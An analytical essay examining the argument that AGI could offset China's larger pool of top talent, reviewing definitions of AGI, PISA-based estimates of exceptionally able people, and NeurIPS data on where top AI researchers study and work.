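# Could artificial general intelligence offset China's larger pool of talent? The argument and the US-China race built on it

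## What is the argument that AGI could close the talent gap with China?

China has about four times as many people as the United States. Several writers on the rivalry between the two countries infer that China has, or will soon have, far more top talent, meaning the small group of people whose ability or output in science and engineering far exceeds the average. The talent gap is the difference between the two countries in the number of such people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. If an AGI could do what the best researchers and engineers do, a country could run as many copies of it as its compute (its capacity to train and run AI systems) allowed. The United States has more compute than China, so it might be able to offset the talent gap by running more copies.

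Hardly anyone seems to have set out this whole argument in one place. Economists have made the claims about talent, while bloggers and think tanks have made those about compute and lasting leads, and readers have to connect them. The literature on the broader subject is also thin. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), begins by saying that AGI's effect on US-China competition has received "comparatively less rigorous attention" than the technology itself.

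### What kind of AGI the argument requires

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). People have since applied it to machines with very different levels of capability, and the talent argument works for only some of them.

The most commercially important definition of AGI is in the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes newer company principles that put less emphasis on AGI. The word "most" is a problem for the talent argument because frontier research is a small share of all paid work. A system could take over most office jobs, and so meet OpenAI's definition, while the hardest scientific problems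 still required people.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and distinguishes this human-level AI from "economy-level" AI. That bar is too low for the talent argument, because people who worry about China's talent are not worried about a shortage of well-educated American adults. The paper's scoring still shows how uneven a system's abilities can be. In October 2025, it gave GPT-5, then a new OpenAI model, full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

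Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, from 2023, is more useful here because it separates depth from breadth. Its levels are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman, and each can apply to a narrow system or a general one. The levels correspond to human percentiles, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that how they correspond needs to be specified further. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose testing a system on ten mental faculties, including reasoning, memory and social cognition, and comparing it with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

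Even the 99th percentile may fall short of top talent. One adult in a hundred scores that high on a given faculty, about 2.3 standard deviations (SDs, a measure of how widely scores spread) above the average. Some writers on the talent gap have in mind people four SDs above the average, or roughly one in 30,000 in a normal distribution. Far fewer than one adult in a hundred would score in the top hundredth on all ten faculties at once, but they would be rare for their breadth, and a great chemist can be quite ordinary on nine of the ten.

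*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a table of rival definitions of AGI. The one closest to what the argument requires is by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, who define AGI as a machine that outperforms even the cleverest people at every kind of mental work. The argument needs that level of ability, so a fully general system that was only competent would not be enough, but it doesn't need that breadth. A system with virtuoso ability in science and engineering would be enough even if it failed at everything else, as long as it was cheap enough to run in large numbers.

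### The five premises

Put in order, the argument has five premises.

1. China has, or will soon have, many more top people than the United States.
2. AI can do the work of top people.
3. The United States could run more of that AI than China could.
4. An American lead in AGI would last.
5. More talent, human or artificial, decides national competition.

The practical conclusion is that the United States should reach AGI first.

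Justin Yifu Lin, a former chief economist of the World Bank, argued in Asia Times (2021) that China should have four times as many geniuses as the United States because it has four times as many people. He assumed that exceptional people make up the same share of every population, and added that success in innovation depends on their absolute number, not their share. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a calculation that also takes account of schooling. With four times the population, and students about twice as likely to study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, China would have about eight times as many engineers and scientists. Graduate engineers are not necessarily geniuses in Lin's sense, so the two figures cover different groups, and neither is based on direct observation of top talent.

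Lin therefore also accepts the premise that talent decides national competition, as do others. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek showcases China's great strides in nurturing AI talent*, an opinion piece published after the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, says that "a tech war is ultimately a talent war" and that brains will decide it rather than machines. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech and what the US is overlooking* argues that the competition centers on the conditions that produce technical talent, more than on chips and subsidies. Both pieces rely on a distinction between brains and machines that AGI would blur, because a country short of talent could buy chips instead if machines could do the work of the best brains.

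The country with more compute could run more AI, and Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says the United States has ten times China's compute and a growing advantage. The argument also assumes that a lead would last. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how Washington policy circles adopted a stronger version of this premise, that whoever built AGI first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" and seize lasting dominance, and how this hardened into a strategy of stopping China from getting there first. RAND, a research institute, treats whether a lead would last as an open question and models when economic feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting one.

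Writers on the US-China rivalry tend to assume the remaining premise, that AI can do top people's work. CNAS, for example, assumes a world in which AGI exists or is imminent and asks what follows. That is reasonable for a study of geopolitics, but such a study is not evidence for the premise.

AGI has a problem to solve here only if China has an advantage in top people and talent contributes to national power. The claims about what AI can do and who can run it explain how AGI would solve that problem. The claim that a lead in AGI would last is the reason to hurry, because if China could build its own AGI a year later, it would soon have both the machines and the larger pool of people.

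The conclusion also relies on two assumptions beyond the premises, that hurrying is safe and that an AI lead turns into power. CNAS denies that a lead turns into power automatically, because a state would still have to apply AGI to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but warns that a strategy of maximum acceleration and maximum denial of chips could turn out far worse than the threat. SCSP, a Washington policy group, considers in its *AGI Memo* (2025) which government is better organised to benefit from AGI once it arrives.

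### Early versions

The closest precursor to this argument is a newspaper column, *Will China supplant US hegemony?* (Rogoff, 2018). Rogoff criticised fellow economists who thought China's economic supremacy inevitable because it had four times as many people as the US. Many of them, he noted, also expected robots and AI to take most jobs. The two beliefs are hard to reconcile. If machines come to dominate production over the next century, a huge workforce stops being an asset, and a huge population to care for, ageing fast and subject to controls on information, might be "more of a hindrance". Project Syndicate, which first published the column, wrote in its introduction that China's labour advantage "could become a handicap tomorrow".

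Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, was writing about labour in general, and his column doesn't mention AGI or top talent. His mechanism doesn't carry over to top researchers because it relies on the expense of supporting hundreds of millions of people without work. China could support a few hundred thousand surplus physicists without much expense, so machines that matched top researchers could remove its advantage without creating a financial burden.

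Rogoff also wrote that once machines reduce China's manufacturing advantage, the ability to lead in technology matters more, and he doubted that China's centralised system would foster it. This reasoning counts against the talent argument as much as for it, because a large pool of able researchers should help a country lead in technology. He did not address that possibility, though he observed that India has a similar population and trails far behind, which is awkward for anyone who, like Lin, judges innovative strength by number of people. *To what extent is Shenzhen already the leading global microscale hardware community*, a response on the economics site Equitable Growth, objected that he had overlooked Shenzhen, which was by then at least as much a centre of innovation in small high-tech devices as anywhere else.

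Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same technology. He argued in Asia Times that human capital becomes the critical input in industries with short research cycles, which favours a country with many people and less money. In a more recent version from Peking University, AI and big data are central to this change, and China's lower income per head becomes largely irrelevant. He still named the talent pool as a driver of innovation in March 2026, as Xin reported in *China has potential to grow at around 8% a year through 2035* (2026). AGI of the kind the talent argument requires would undermine this reasoning, because a country could buy research labour by building data centres, and money would matter more again.

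A discussion on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI and forecasting, considered top talent and AGI together. In *China-AI forecasts*, posted there in February 2024, an anonymous author judged China very unlikely to be able to seriously challenge American and allied firms without political reform, above all the rule of law. As evidence, the author counted 53 rich countries and territories that are neither oil states nor microstates, of which two are not democracies and none lack the rule of law.

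A commenter, Tomás B., replied by pointing to China's larger pool of talent. He quoted the physicist Steve Hsu, who extrapolated from test scores that China would have some 300,000 people at a level that about 10,000 Americans reach. Such scores measure performance under a given schooling. Tomás B. wrote that if AGI did not arrive within five to ten years, there was "a very good chance it comes from China", though he expected AGI within a few years. Five to ten years from the date of the post is early 2029 to early 2034.

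Tomás B. made a claim about timing, which differs from the idea that AGI would offset the gap. He treated talent as a slow advantage that decides who builds AGI if the work takes long enough. On his view, an early AGI favours the United States because it would arrive before China's larger talent pool has its effect. Another commenter replied that the same arithmetic would give Japan three times as many people at that level as the United States, yet Japan did not become the centre of world technology. One country doesn't refute the link between talent and power, but it shows that institutions, capital or something else can outweigh a threefold advantage.

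In the same LessWrong thread, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo questioned whether being first would matter for long. If an American company built AGI in 2026, he expected China to have it "within a year or so", or in two to four years if it lacked the key ideas. He suggested that China could catch up by pooling its AI compute, even if it had only a tenth as much as the United States, because the leading American project might use only a twentieth of the American total. He called those numbers illustrative. Wei Dai, another participant, replied that the United States might preserve its lead by using its AGI to sabotage the Chinese project. A later LessWrong post, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, collected confident predictions about Chinese AI from the community and criticized it for not acknowledging those that had failed.

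Gabriel Weinberg, in *A U.S.-China tech tie is a big win for China*, gives a more complete version of the argument under a real name, though he too counts the whole population rather than its most able part. An economy's size is its population times its output per person. China has about four times as many people as the United States and a quarter of the output per person, so the two economies are now of similar size. If technology spread through China's workforce until output per person reached two thirds of the American level, and its population were still three times as large as America's, its economy would be twice as big, with more to spend on research and defence. Equal technology therefore favours China, so the United States has to be many years ahead. Weinberg thinks AI automation doesn't change this, because China keeps its population advantage if jobs survive, and leadership in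 AI matters even more if they vanish.

### Shrinking the gap, reversing it, or making it irrelevant

People who say that AGI would "close" the talent gap may mean any of three things, each requiring a different amount of AI. The examples below use Lin's ratio, counting America's top people as 1 unit of talent and China's as 4. They assume that AI can fully replace such people, so that human and artificial talent can be added together. The quantities of AI are invented to show the logic.

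| Case | China (people + AI) | United States (people + AI) | China's total ÷ US total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 4.0 |
| A little AI, equal | 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2.0 |
| United States runs somewhat more | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1.7 |
| United States runs much more | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 0.7 |
| Vast AI, equal | 4 + 1,000 = 1,004 | 1 + 1,000 = 1,001 | 1.0 |

The gap is easy to shrink if the ratio matters, since even equal amounts of AI in both countries halve the ratio in the second row. The absolute difference in that row stays at three units, and it falls only when the United States runs more AI than China.

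Reversing the talent gap is harder, because American AI has to exceed Chinese AI by more than the whole human gap, which is three units in this example. This version of the argument depends most on the United States keeping a large lead in compute.

China's advantage in human talent could become irrelevant even if the United States had no lead in AI. Once each country runs a thousand units of artificial talent, three units of human talent make almost no difference. But this should give the United States little reassurance, because the contest would then depend on chips, electricity, factories and whatever else limits the use of AI. If China ran 1,000 units to America's 500, it would have a two-to-one lead for reasons unrelated to its people.

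This argument assumes that AI replaces top people. If it multiplies what each of them can do, equal access would leave China's fourfold advantage unchanged. To close the gap, the United States would need AI that raised its researchers' output four times as much as China's AI raised theirs.

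## How many exceptionally able people does each country have?

Nobody has counted the exceptionally able people in China or the United States. The figures people use are estimates based on school tests. Writers take the average and spread of a country's scores, assume the scores follow a normal distribution (a symmetrical bell curve), and calculate how many people should have very high scores.

The test is usually PISA, which covers mathematics, science and reading. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, gives it to samples of 15-year-olds every three or four years. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, PISA measures how far pupils have acquired the knowledge and skills they need to participate fully in modern societies.

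### Steve Hsu's calculation

Hsu calculated the figures mentioned on LessWrong, 300,000 Chinese and 10,000 Americans, in 2008 from the PISA 2006 mathematics results. He was checking a claim that East Asian scores are less spread out than Western ones and so yield fewer geniuses despite a higher average. He found no sign of a smaller spread, and added the headcount for China at the end as an extrapolation.

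Hsu took the OECD average as 500 points with an SD of 90. Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan together averaged 548. He set the bar for exceptional ability at four SDs above the OECD average, or 860 points. He based this on a talk by Lawrence Summers, who guessed, without measuring it, that physicists at a top-25 research university are three and a half to four SDs above average.

The rest is a matter of finding how many SDs separate each average from 860 and looking up the tail of the normal curve.

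- For the OECD, (860 − 500) ÷ 90 = 4.0 SDs, which about 1 person in 32,000 exceeds (Hsu had 1 in 33,000). A population of 300 million then contains about 9,500 such people.
- For the three East Asian economies, (860 − 548) ÷ 90 = 3.47 SDs, which about 1 person in 3,800 exceeds (Hsu had 1 in 4,000). Applied to China's 1.3 billion people, that gives about 342,000, which Hsu put at "something like 300k".

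A half-SD difference between the averages thus produces an eightfold difference in the share of people above the bar, and China's larger population makes the gap in absolute numbers wider still. The arithmetic is right, but small changes to the inputs greatly change the answer.

| Assumption | Average | SD | Share above 860 | People above 860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, as Hsu had it | 500 | 90 | 1 in 32,000 | 9,500 |
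| China, as Hsu had it | 548 | 90 | 1 in 3,800 | 342,000 |
| China with a smaller spread | 548 | 80 | 1 in 21,000 | 63,000 |
| China with a larger spread | 548 | 95 | 1 in 2,000 | 665,000 |
| China with half the lead in the average | 524 | 90 | 1 in 10,600 | 123,000 |

Both alternative spreads are plausible. Hsu himself extracted an SD of 95 for the three East Asian economies, then used 90 for the headcount. Finland had the same average as those three, 548, but an SD of only 80. Lowering the SD by ten points barely changes the middle of the distribution, but it cuts the Chinese headcount by more than four fifths.

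The American figure is just as sensitive to the assumptions behind it. Hsu used the OECD average for the United States. If the true American average had been 25 points lower, the count would have fallen from 9,500 to about 2,800, and if the American SD had been 95, it would have risen to about 23,000. The cutoff matters too, since Summers's guess was a range. At three and a half SDs instead of four, the same method gives 70,000 exceptional Americans and two million exceptional Chinese.

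China leads in every row of the table, with ratios ranging from about 7 to 1 to 70 to 1. That is a very wide range for a number that people quote as if it had been counted directly. Even this range depends on the assumptions that the normal curve holds in the far tail and that three small economies can represent China.

### Why PISA can't measure people this rare

According to the OECD's note on the United States, 4,625 American pupils in 144 schools took PISA in 2025, representing about 3.58 million 15-year-olds. If one person in 32,000 is above the threshold, a sample of that size would contain an average of 0.14 such pupils. Even the worldwide sample of some 760,000 pupils would contain only about two dozen, assuming every country matched the OECD scores of 2006.

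PISA is also poorly suited to identifying pupils this able. The test lasts two hours and each pupil sits two subjects, so mathematics gets about an hour at most. A pupil who answers everything correctly might be the best in a thousand or the best in a million. The top level in mathematics, Level 6, starts at 669 points, nearly 200 below Hsu's bar. Hsu derived his spreads from the share of pupils above 669, which on his figures was about 3% across the OECD and 10% in the three East Asian economies. He was extrapolating from the top tenth or thirtieth of pupils to the best in many thousands, and he warned that extending the curve so far was "not necessarily reliable".

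The published percentiles show how well the normal curve fits nearer the average. On a normal curve, the 10th and 90th percentiles each lie 1.28 SDs from the average. *PISA 2025* (2026), the national report for England by the Oxford University Centre for Educational Assessment and UCL Institute of Education, gives an OECD average of 463 for mathematics in 2025, with 341 at the 10th percentile and 585 at the 90th. Both are 122 points from the average, which implies an SD of about 95. England's scores are nearly as symmetrical.

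Singapore's scores are spread unevenly around the average. The average was 563, with the 10th percentile 151 points below it and the 90th only 132 above. The full range between the two percentiles implies an SD of 110, while the upper half alone implies 103. With an SD of 110, 1 Singaporean pupil in 180 would score above 844, which is about four SDs above the 2025 OECD average. With an SD of 103, 1 in 310 would. Both SDs are reasonable readings of the same published numbers, and the ratio between the two estimates would grow with a higher bar.

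A good fit in the middle is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the bell shape comes from the scoring. The statistical model that turns PISA answers into scores assumes that ability is normally distributed among pupils with similar backgrounds.

### PISA 2025

The OECD's newest results, published on 8 September 2026, include pupils from mainland China, but only from Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang. These four areas came first in mathematics by a wide margin. High performers are pupils at Level 5 or 6.

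| Mathematics, PISA 2025 | Average score | High performers |
|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese areas | 612 | 54% |
| Singapore | 563 | 37% |
| Taiwan | 546 | 32% |
| South Korea | 522 | 23% |
| Hong Kong | 522 | 21% |
| United States | 463 | 8% |
| OECD average | 463 | 8% |

Too few American schools and pupils took part, and the OECD could neither rule out bias in the results nor tell which direction it would go. Chalkbeat (2026) noted that only Albania's results were similarly uncertain. In the OECD's most extreme case, missing schools alone could have moved American scores by about 15% of an SD. That shift is small next to a gap of 149 points, but in a calculation like Hsu's it would almost double or almost halve the number of exceptional Americans.

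The OECD estimates that pupils of about 15 gain some 20 points in a year of schooling, so a gap of 149 points would put the four Chinese areas more than seven years ahead of the United States. It warns against applying this estimate mechanically to differences between countries. The warning is justified, because the OECD's *PISA 2012 Results*, in which Shanghai alone scored 613, equated a lead of 119 points with almost three years of schooling, or around 40 points a year. At that rate, the United States is less than four years behind.

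The high performers can be compared without assuming a bell curve. In the United States they are 8% of the 3.58 million pupils that PISA represents, or about 286,000. In the four Chinese areas 54% of pupils reach that level, so about 530,000 15-year-olds would be enough to match the whole United States. The areas very probably have more than that, since 530,000 is fewer than 3 in every 1,000 of their 196 million inhabitants. So a small part of China probably produces more teenagers who are very good at school mathematics than the whole United States does. This is the best evidence from test scores for the first premise of the talent argument, but it concerns roughly the top twelfth of American pupils, most of whom will never be exceptional researchers.

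Extrapolating the new figures to Hsu's bar gives an absurd result. We can infer almost nothing about the spread of Chinese scores from the 54%, because Level 5 begins at 607, just below the four areas' average of 612, and slightly more than half the pupils would pass it on any normal curve with that average. Two other figures offer clues to the spread. The OECD puts the four areas' standard deviation in science at under 90. Ou (2026), in *透视PISA中国成绩单*, a report for China Education Daily, gives the share of low performers in mathematics as 4%, which would imply a standard deviation of about 110.

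With an SD of 90, 1 in 200 people in these areas, or about a million, would clear the new bar of 844 points. With an SD of 110, 1 in 57 would, or 3.4 million. Hsu's estimate for the whole of China was about 300,000. The bar probably no longer picks out the same sort of person, because it is hard to believe that 1 in 57 people in Jiangsu is a match for a physicist at a leading research university. The bar depends on how well OECD schools teach, and a school system that teaches the tested mathematics much better can lift many good pupils over it without turning them into top talent.

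### The rest of China

China's 2020 census counted 196 million people in the four areas, about 14% of the national total of 1.41 billion. Yang (2026), in *Asian teens race ahead of peers for reading, science and math*, mentions the common criticism that these areas are among the country's wealthiest, so their scores don't reflect China's pupils as a whole. Mint makes the same point.

The choice of provinces has mattered before. In PISA 2015, the Chinese entry covered Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Guangdong and averaged 531 in mathematics. In 2018, Zhejiang replaced Guangdong and the average rose to 591. Other things may have changed in those three years, but Guangdong is itself a rich coastal province, and the published Chinese results have never included the poor interior.

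Schooling is much weaker in the interior. Scott Rozelle and Natalie Hell reported in their 2020 book *Invisible China* that only about 30% of China's labour force had any high-school education, a low share for a middle-income country. They traced part of the problem in the villages to untreated anaemia, intestinal worms and poor eyesight. Poor eyesight is cheap to correct. In a randomised trial in western China, published in the BMJ in 2014, free glasses raised short-sighted pupils' mathematics scores by about a tenth of a standard deviation. If a whole population's average rose by that much, the number of exceptional people estimated by Hsu's method would rise by over 40%.

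In the 2020 census, people aged 15 and over averaged 12.6 years of schooling in Beijing and 11.8 in Shanghai, but only 10.2 in Jiangsu and 9.8 in Zhejiang. The national average was 9.9, and the average in Guizhou, a poor province in the south-west, was 8.8. These figures include old people and migrants who went to school elsewhere, so they aren't a good guide to what 15-year-olds know today. But they suggest that the four areas are less uniformly elite than critics of the Chinese results sometimes imply.

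Xin Tao, who directs a centre for monitoring school quality at Beijing Normal University, told Ou that urban-rural differences and differences between schools persist in the tested areas but are smaller than in 2018. PISA can't show whether the same has happened in Gansu or Guizhou.

The estimate for the missing 86% varies more than tenfold depending on how well its pupils are assumed to score. If they averaged 463, as American pupils do, with the OECD's spread, a normal curve would put about 38,000 of the 1.2 billion people there above the 2025 bar. If they averaged 522, like pupils in South Korea and Hong Kong, the number would be about 440,000. No published PISA result shows which estimate is closer.

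### National IQ figures and mathematics olympiads

Some writers on this subject use tables of average IQ by country instead of PISA. Most of these tables are based on the work of Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, whose 2002 book *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* gave figures for 185 countries. They had no test results for 104 of those countries and estimated the figures from neighbouring or similar ones. In a 2010 review of studies of sub-Saharan Africa, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues found that Lynn and Vanhanen had selected samples unsystematically and arrived at averages well below what the wider literature supports. The demographer Rebecca Sear concluded in 2022 that the datasets are not accurate, unbiased or comparable measures of ability across the world. Hsu also called most studies of national IQ "quite crude", although he noted that their results tend to correlate with PISA's.

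The criticism is most damaging for the poorest countries, which have far less test data than China. But estimating how many exceptionally able people China has requires an average and a spread of scores that are accurate to within a few points. A dataset that mixes different tests, years and kinds of sample can't provide that accuracy, so using IQ instead of PISA scores makes the estimate less reliable.

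Mathematics olympiads have the opposite weakness. Their problems are hard enough to separate people at the extreme, but the results can't show how many such people a country has, because each country sends at most six pupils to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hong Kong can field as large a team as mainland China. As a check on his result, Hsu pointed out that about half of the top 15 countries in 2007 were East Asian. That is some evidence that pupils there do well at the very top as well as on average. The rankings also reflect how hard each country looks for talented teenagers and how long it trains them.

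American teams finished first outright in 2015, 2016, 2018 and 2024, though China has won more often over the decades. If rankings followed the size of the talent pool, a Chinese advantage of 30 to 1 should leave the United States far behind. Good selection and coaching could explain the American victories, but also some of the Chinese ones.

Olympiad results are more useful as evidence that early ability is related to later research. For their 2020 paper, *Invisible Geniuses*, Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule followed participants into their careers and found that higher scorers went on to produce more mathematics, but that participants from poorer countries were less likely to do so than those from rich countries with the same scores. A count of able teenagers therefore overstates how many researchers a country will get, and by more where opportunities are worse.

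### Does the headcount depend on the cause?

None of these scores can show that one people is inherently more able than another. Pupils in Shanghai and Ohio differ in their schools, homework, curriculum, family expectations and how seriously they take the test, and PISA cannot separate these influences from inheritance. Averages also change too fast for genes to explain. In the OECD countries with comparable results over time, the average mathematics score fell from 490 in 2018 to 465 in 2025, according to the Oxford University Centre for Educational Assessment and UCL Institute of Education. That fall is half the size of the East Asian lead in Hsu's calculation. Between 2022 and 2025, the United Arab Emirates gained 21 points and Vietnam lost 26.

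Twin studies, though often cited, also don't settle whether differences between populations are genetic. They estimate how much of the variation within one population is associated with genetic differences under that population's living conditions. Two populations with different schools can have different averages for purely environmental reasons, even if much of the variation within each is heritable.

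When a reader objected that PISA scores owe a lot to education, Hsu replied that the cause doesn't matter for estimating a country's human capital, which only requires knowing what its 15-year-olds can do. If 12% of pupils reach the top level in Taiwan and 2% do in France, he argued, Taiwan can expect to produce more good engineers relative to its size. He compared this to a region's cancer rates, which are worth knowing even if nobody can explain them.

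Hsu is right about pupils who have taken the test, because the comparison of high performers in the four Chinese areas and the United States doesn't depend on why the Chinese pupils do well. But PISA had never sampled most of his 300,000 people. He applied the results of Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan to 1.3 billion mainland Chinese, and that step requires an explanation of why the mainland would score like its richer neighbours.

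In the same exchange, Hsu said he expected nearly all of China to perform similarly "once the standard of living and education levels improve", and he thought that at most 200 to 300 million people there had a middle-class life at the time. Applying his rate of 1 in 3,800 to them alone gives between 53,000 and 79,000 people. So the 300,000 is best read as a forecast that depends on how quickly schools in places like Gansu and Guizhou catch up with Hong Kong's.

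## Where do the top AI researchers come from, and where do they work?

School tests only allow estimates of how many exceptional people a country has. Top AI researchers can be counted directly, because people who publish at the field's leading conference post profiles showing where they studied and who employs them. This count doesn't show how many top chemists or chip designers a country has, but AI researchers matter most to the talent argument because they would build AGI.

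### The conference count

MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, began tracking AI talent with the 2018 papers from NeurIPS (Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), which accepts about a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers did only about 9% of the most elite work there. For the next edition of its tracker, it randomly selected 175 of the 1,428 papers at the 2019 conference and looked up all 675 authors. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 59% of these authors were at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. By 2022, the shares were 42% and 28%. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points for the 2022 data, which covered 186 papers and 867 authors.

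MacroPolo treated the country of a person's first degree as their origin, which is a rough proxy. Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision pioneer who grew up in Sichuan and went to Princeton as an undergraduate, would count as American talent.

MacroPolo closed in 2025. Damien Ma, who had led it, and Binyi Yang revived the tracker at Carnegie China, and the Carnegie Endowment published their results in September 2026 as *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* The 2025 conference had 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of those authors from first degree to current employer. They took the career histories from OpenReview, where researchers submit papers and describe their own backgrounds (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). AI tools helped process the data, and people checked the results.

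For 2022, they used 3,153 of 9,617 authors, a larger sample than MacroPolo's, which is probably why their American share is 46% and MacroPolo's is 42%. They recorded where people worked in the year after each conference, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, so the 2025 figures describe workplaces in 2026. The table combines figures from that article, The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, and the South Korean newspaper 세계일보's *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상*.

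| NeurIPS authors in the sample | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number traced | 3,153 | 10,280 |
| Working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| First degree from China | 46.3% | 57.4% |
| First degree from the United States | 19.8% | 13.3% |
| China-trained researchers working in China | 56.6% | 68.7% |
| China-trained researchers working in the United States | 31.8% | 21.2% |
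| US-trained researchers working in the United States | about 90% | 88.7% |

China overtook the United States because more of the authors earned their first degree in China and more of those graduates now work there. The two changes contributed about equally to the rise in China's share, but the first alone would not have put China ahead. If the China-trained researchers in the 2025 sample had split between countries as they did in 2022, the United States would still lead by about 40% to 34%.

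The share of NeurIPS authors working in the United States fell between 2022 and 2025, but their number grew. If the samples are representative, it rose from about 4,500 after the 2022 conference to about 8,800 after the 2025 one, while the number working in China rose from about 2,600 to about 10,400.

### The Economist's lower figure

In March 2026, The Economist had applied MacroPolo's method to the same conference. In a random sample of 600 papers by nearly 4,000 researchers, it found that 37% of the researchers worked at Chinese organisations and 32% at American ones, according to La Nación's Spanish translation of the article, *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*.

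Sampling error could explain the four-point difference in China's share. Co-authors often work in the same country, so precision depends more on the number of papers than on the number of authors. MacroPolo's 7-point margin of error is what a sample of 186 papers would give, and the same calculation gives 4 points for 600 papers. The categories may also differ. A Microsoft researcher in Beijing works in China but for an American organisation, so a count by organisation should give China a lower share than a count by location. But it should also give the United States a higher share, and The Economist's American share is lower than Carnegie's.

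A more likely reason is that people outside both countries make up 31% of The Economist's sample but 25% of Carnegie's. First degrees show the same pattern. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* gives The Economist's shares as 51% for China and 12% for the United States, against Carnegie's 57% and 13%. The six-point gap in China's share is too large for sampling error alone. Ma and Yang left out everyone without a full career history, and researchers from other countries may be less likely to have one. These differences matter little for the rivalry, because the ratio of researchers in China to researchers in the United States is almost the same in both studies, 1.16 to 1 in The Economist's and 1.19 to 1 in Carnegie's.

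The Economist projected that the ratio could reach two to one by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continued. The next edition of the data may be a poor test of this, because politics could reduce the number of Chinese authors at the 2026 NeurIPS conference. In March 2026, the organisers appeared to ban institutions under US sanctions, then reversed the decision four days later and apologised. Chinese professional bodies had already withdrawn travel funding and called for a boycott, as The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) recounts.

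### How elite are these researchers?

Ma and Yang call NeurIPS authors the "Navy Seals" of their field. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) took them to represent only roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. The conference accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. The acceptance rate has stayed between a fifth and about a quarter, so it hasn't become much easier to get a given paper in. But the number of authors nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, and the number of exceptionally able people can't have done the same. Either AI has drawn many able people from other fields or the typical author is less exceptional than before, and probably both.

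The United States does better among the top papers and researchers. At ICLR, another leading AI conference, mainland Chinese institutions had 43.7% of all papers in 2026 and American ones had 31.9%. But according to 鉅亨網's *AI研究格局巨變*, American institutions led by about 40% to 30% in spoken presentations, which conferences reserve for a small selection of the best papers. Caixin's *China Has Only a Fraction of the U.S.’ Top AI Research Talent* (2023) reported that a Tsinghua University list of the world's 2,000 leading AI researchers in 2022 included 1,146 in the United States and 232 in China. The ICLR figures suggest that China has narrowed the gap at the top since then.

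Broader counts are too inconsistent to be much help. Digital Science, a data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). TMTPOST's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025) reported 52,000 in China and 63,000 in the United States. The figures for China are close, but those for the United States differ more than fourfold, so the counts must be based on very different definitions of an AI researcher.

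The missing profiles weaken the Carnegie study more than its size suggests. China leads in the sample by 660 people, 4,174 to 3,514, but another 15,397 authors are outside it. If the United States led among them by just over four percentage points, the two countries would be level. Hindustan Times notes that the sample contains too many academics and too few people from industry. Ma and Yang say this affects the direction of the results for Europe but not for the United States or China. They may be right, but the missing industry researchers matter most for AGI.

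### Why American companies can lead with fewer authors

The leading AI companies keep much of their most valuable work secret. OpenAI left the model's size, hardware and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Researchers who move to top firms tend to lose their lead in publications over those who take academic posts. In 2022, Google ranked first among the workplaces of NeurIPS authors, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. By 2025, Google had fallen to seventh and was the only company left in the top ten, while Peking University and Tsinghua had taken the first two places, according to 세계일보. Google's models improved greatly over those three years, so its fall is poor evidence that its researchers got worse.

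Building a frontier model also takes few people compared with these totals. The Economist looked at 483 people who contributed to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing, design and management staff. Several teams that size would still be small next to the roughly 8,800 NeurIPS authors in the United States. A rich company can recruit from anywhere, so the quality of the best few hundred people it can attract matters more to it than the size of the national pool.

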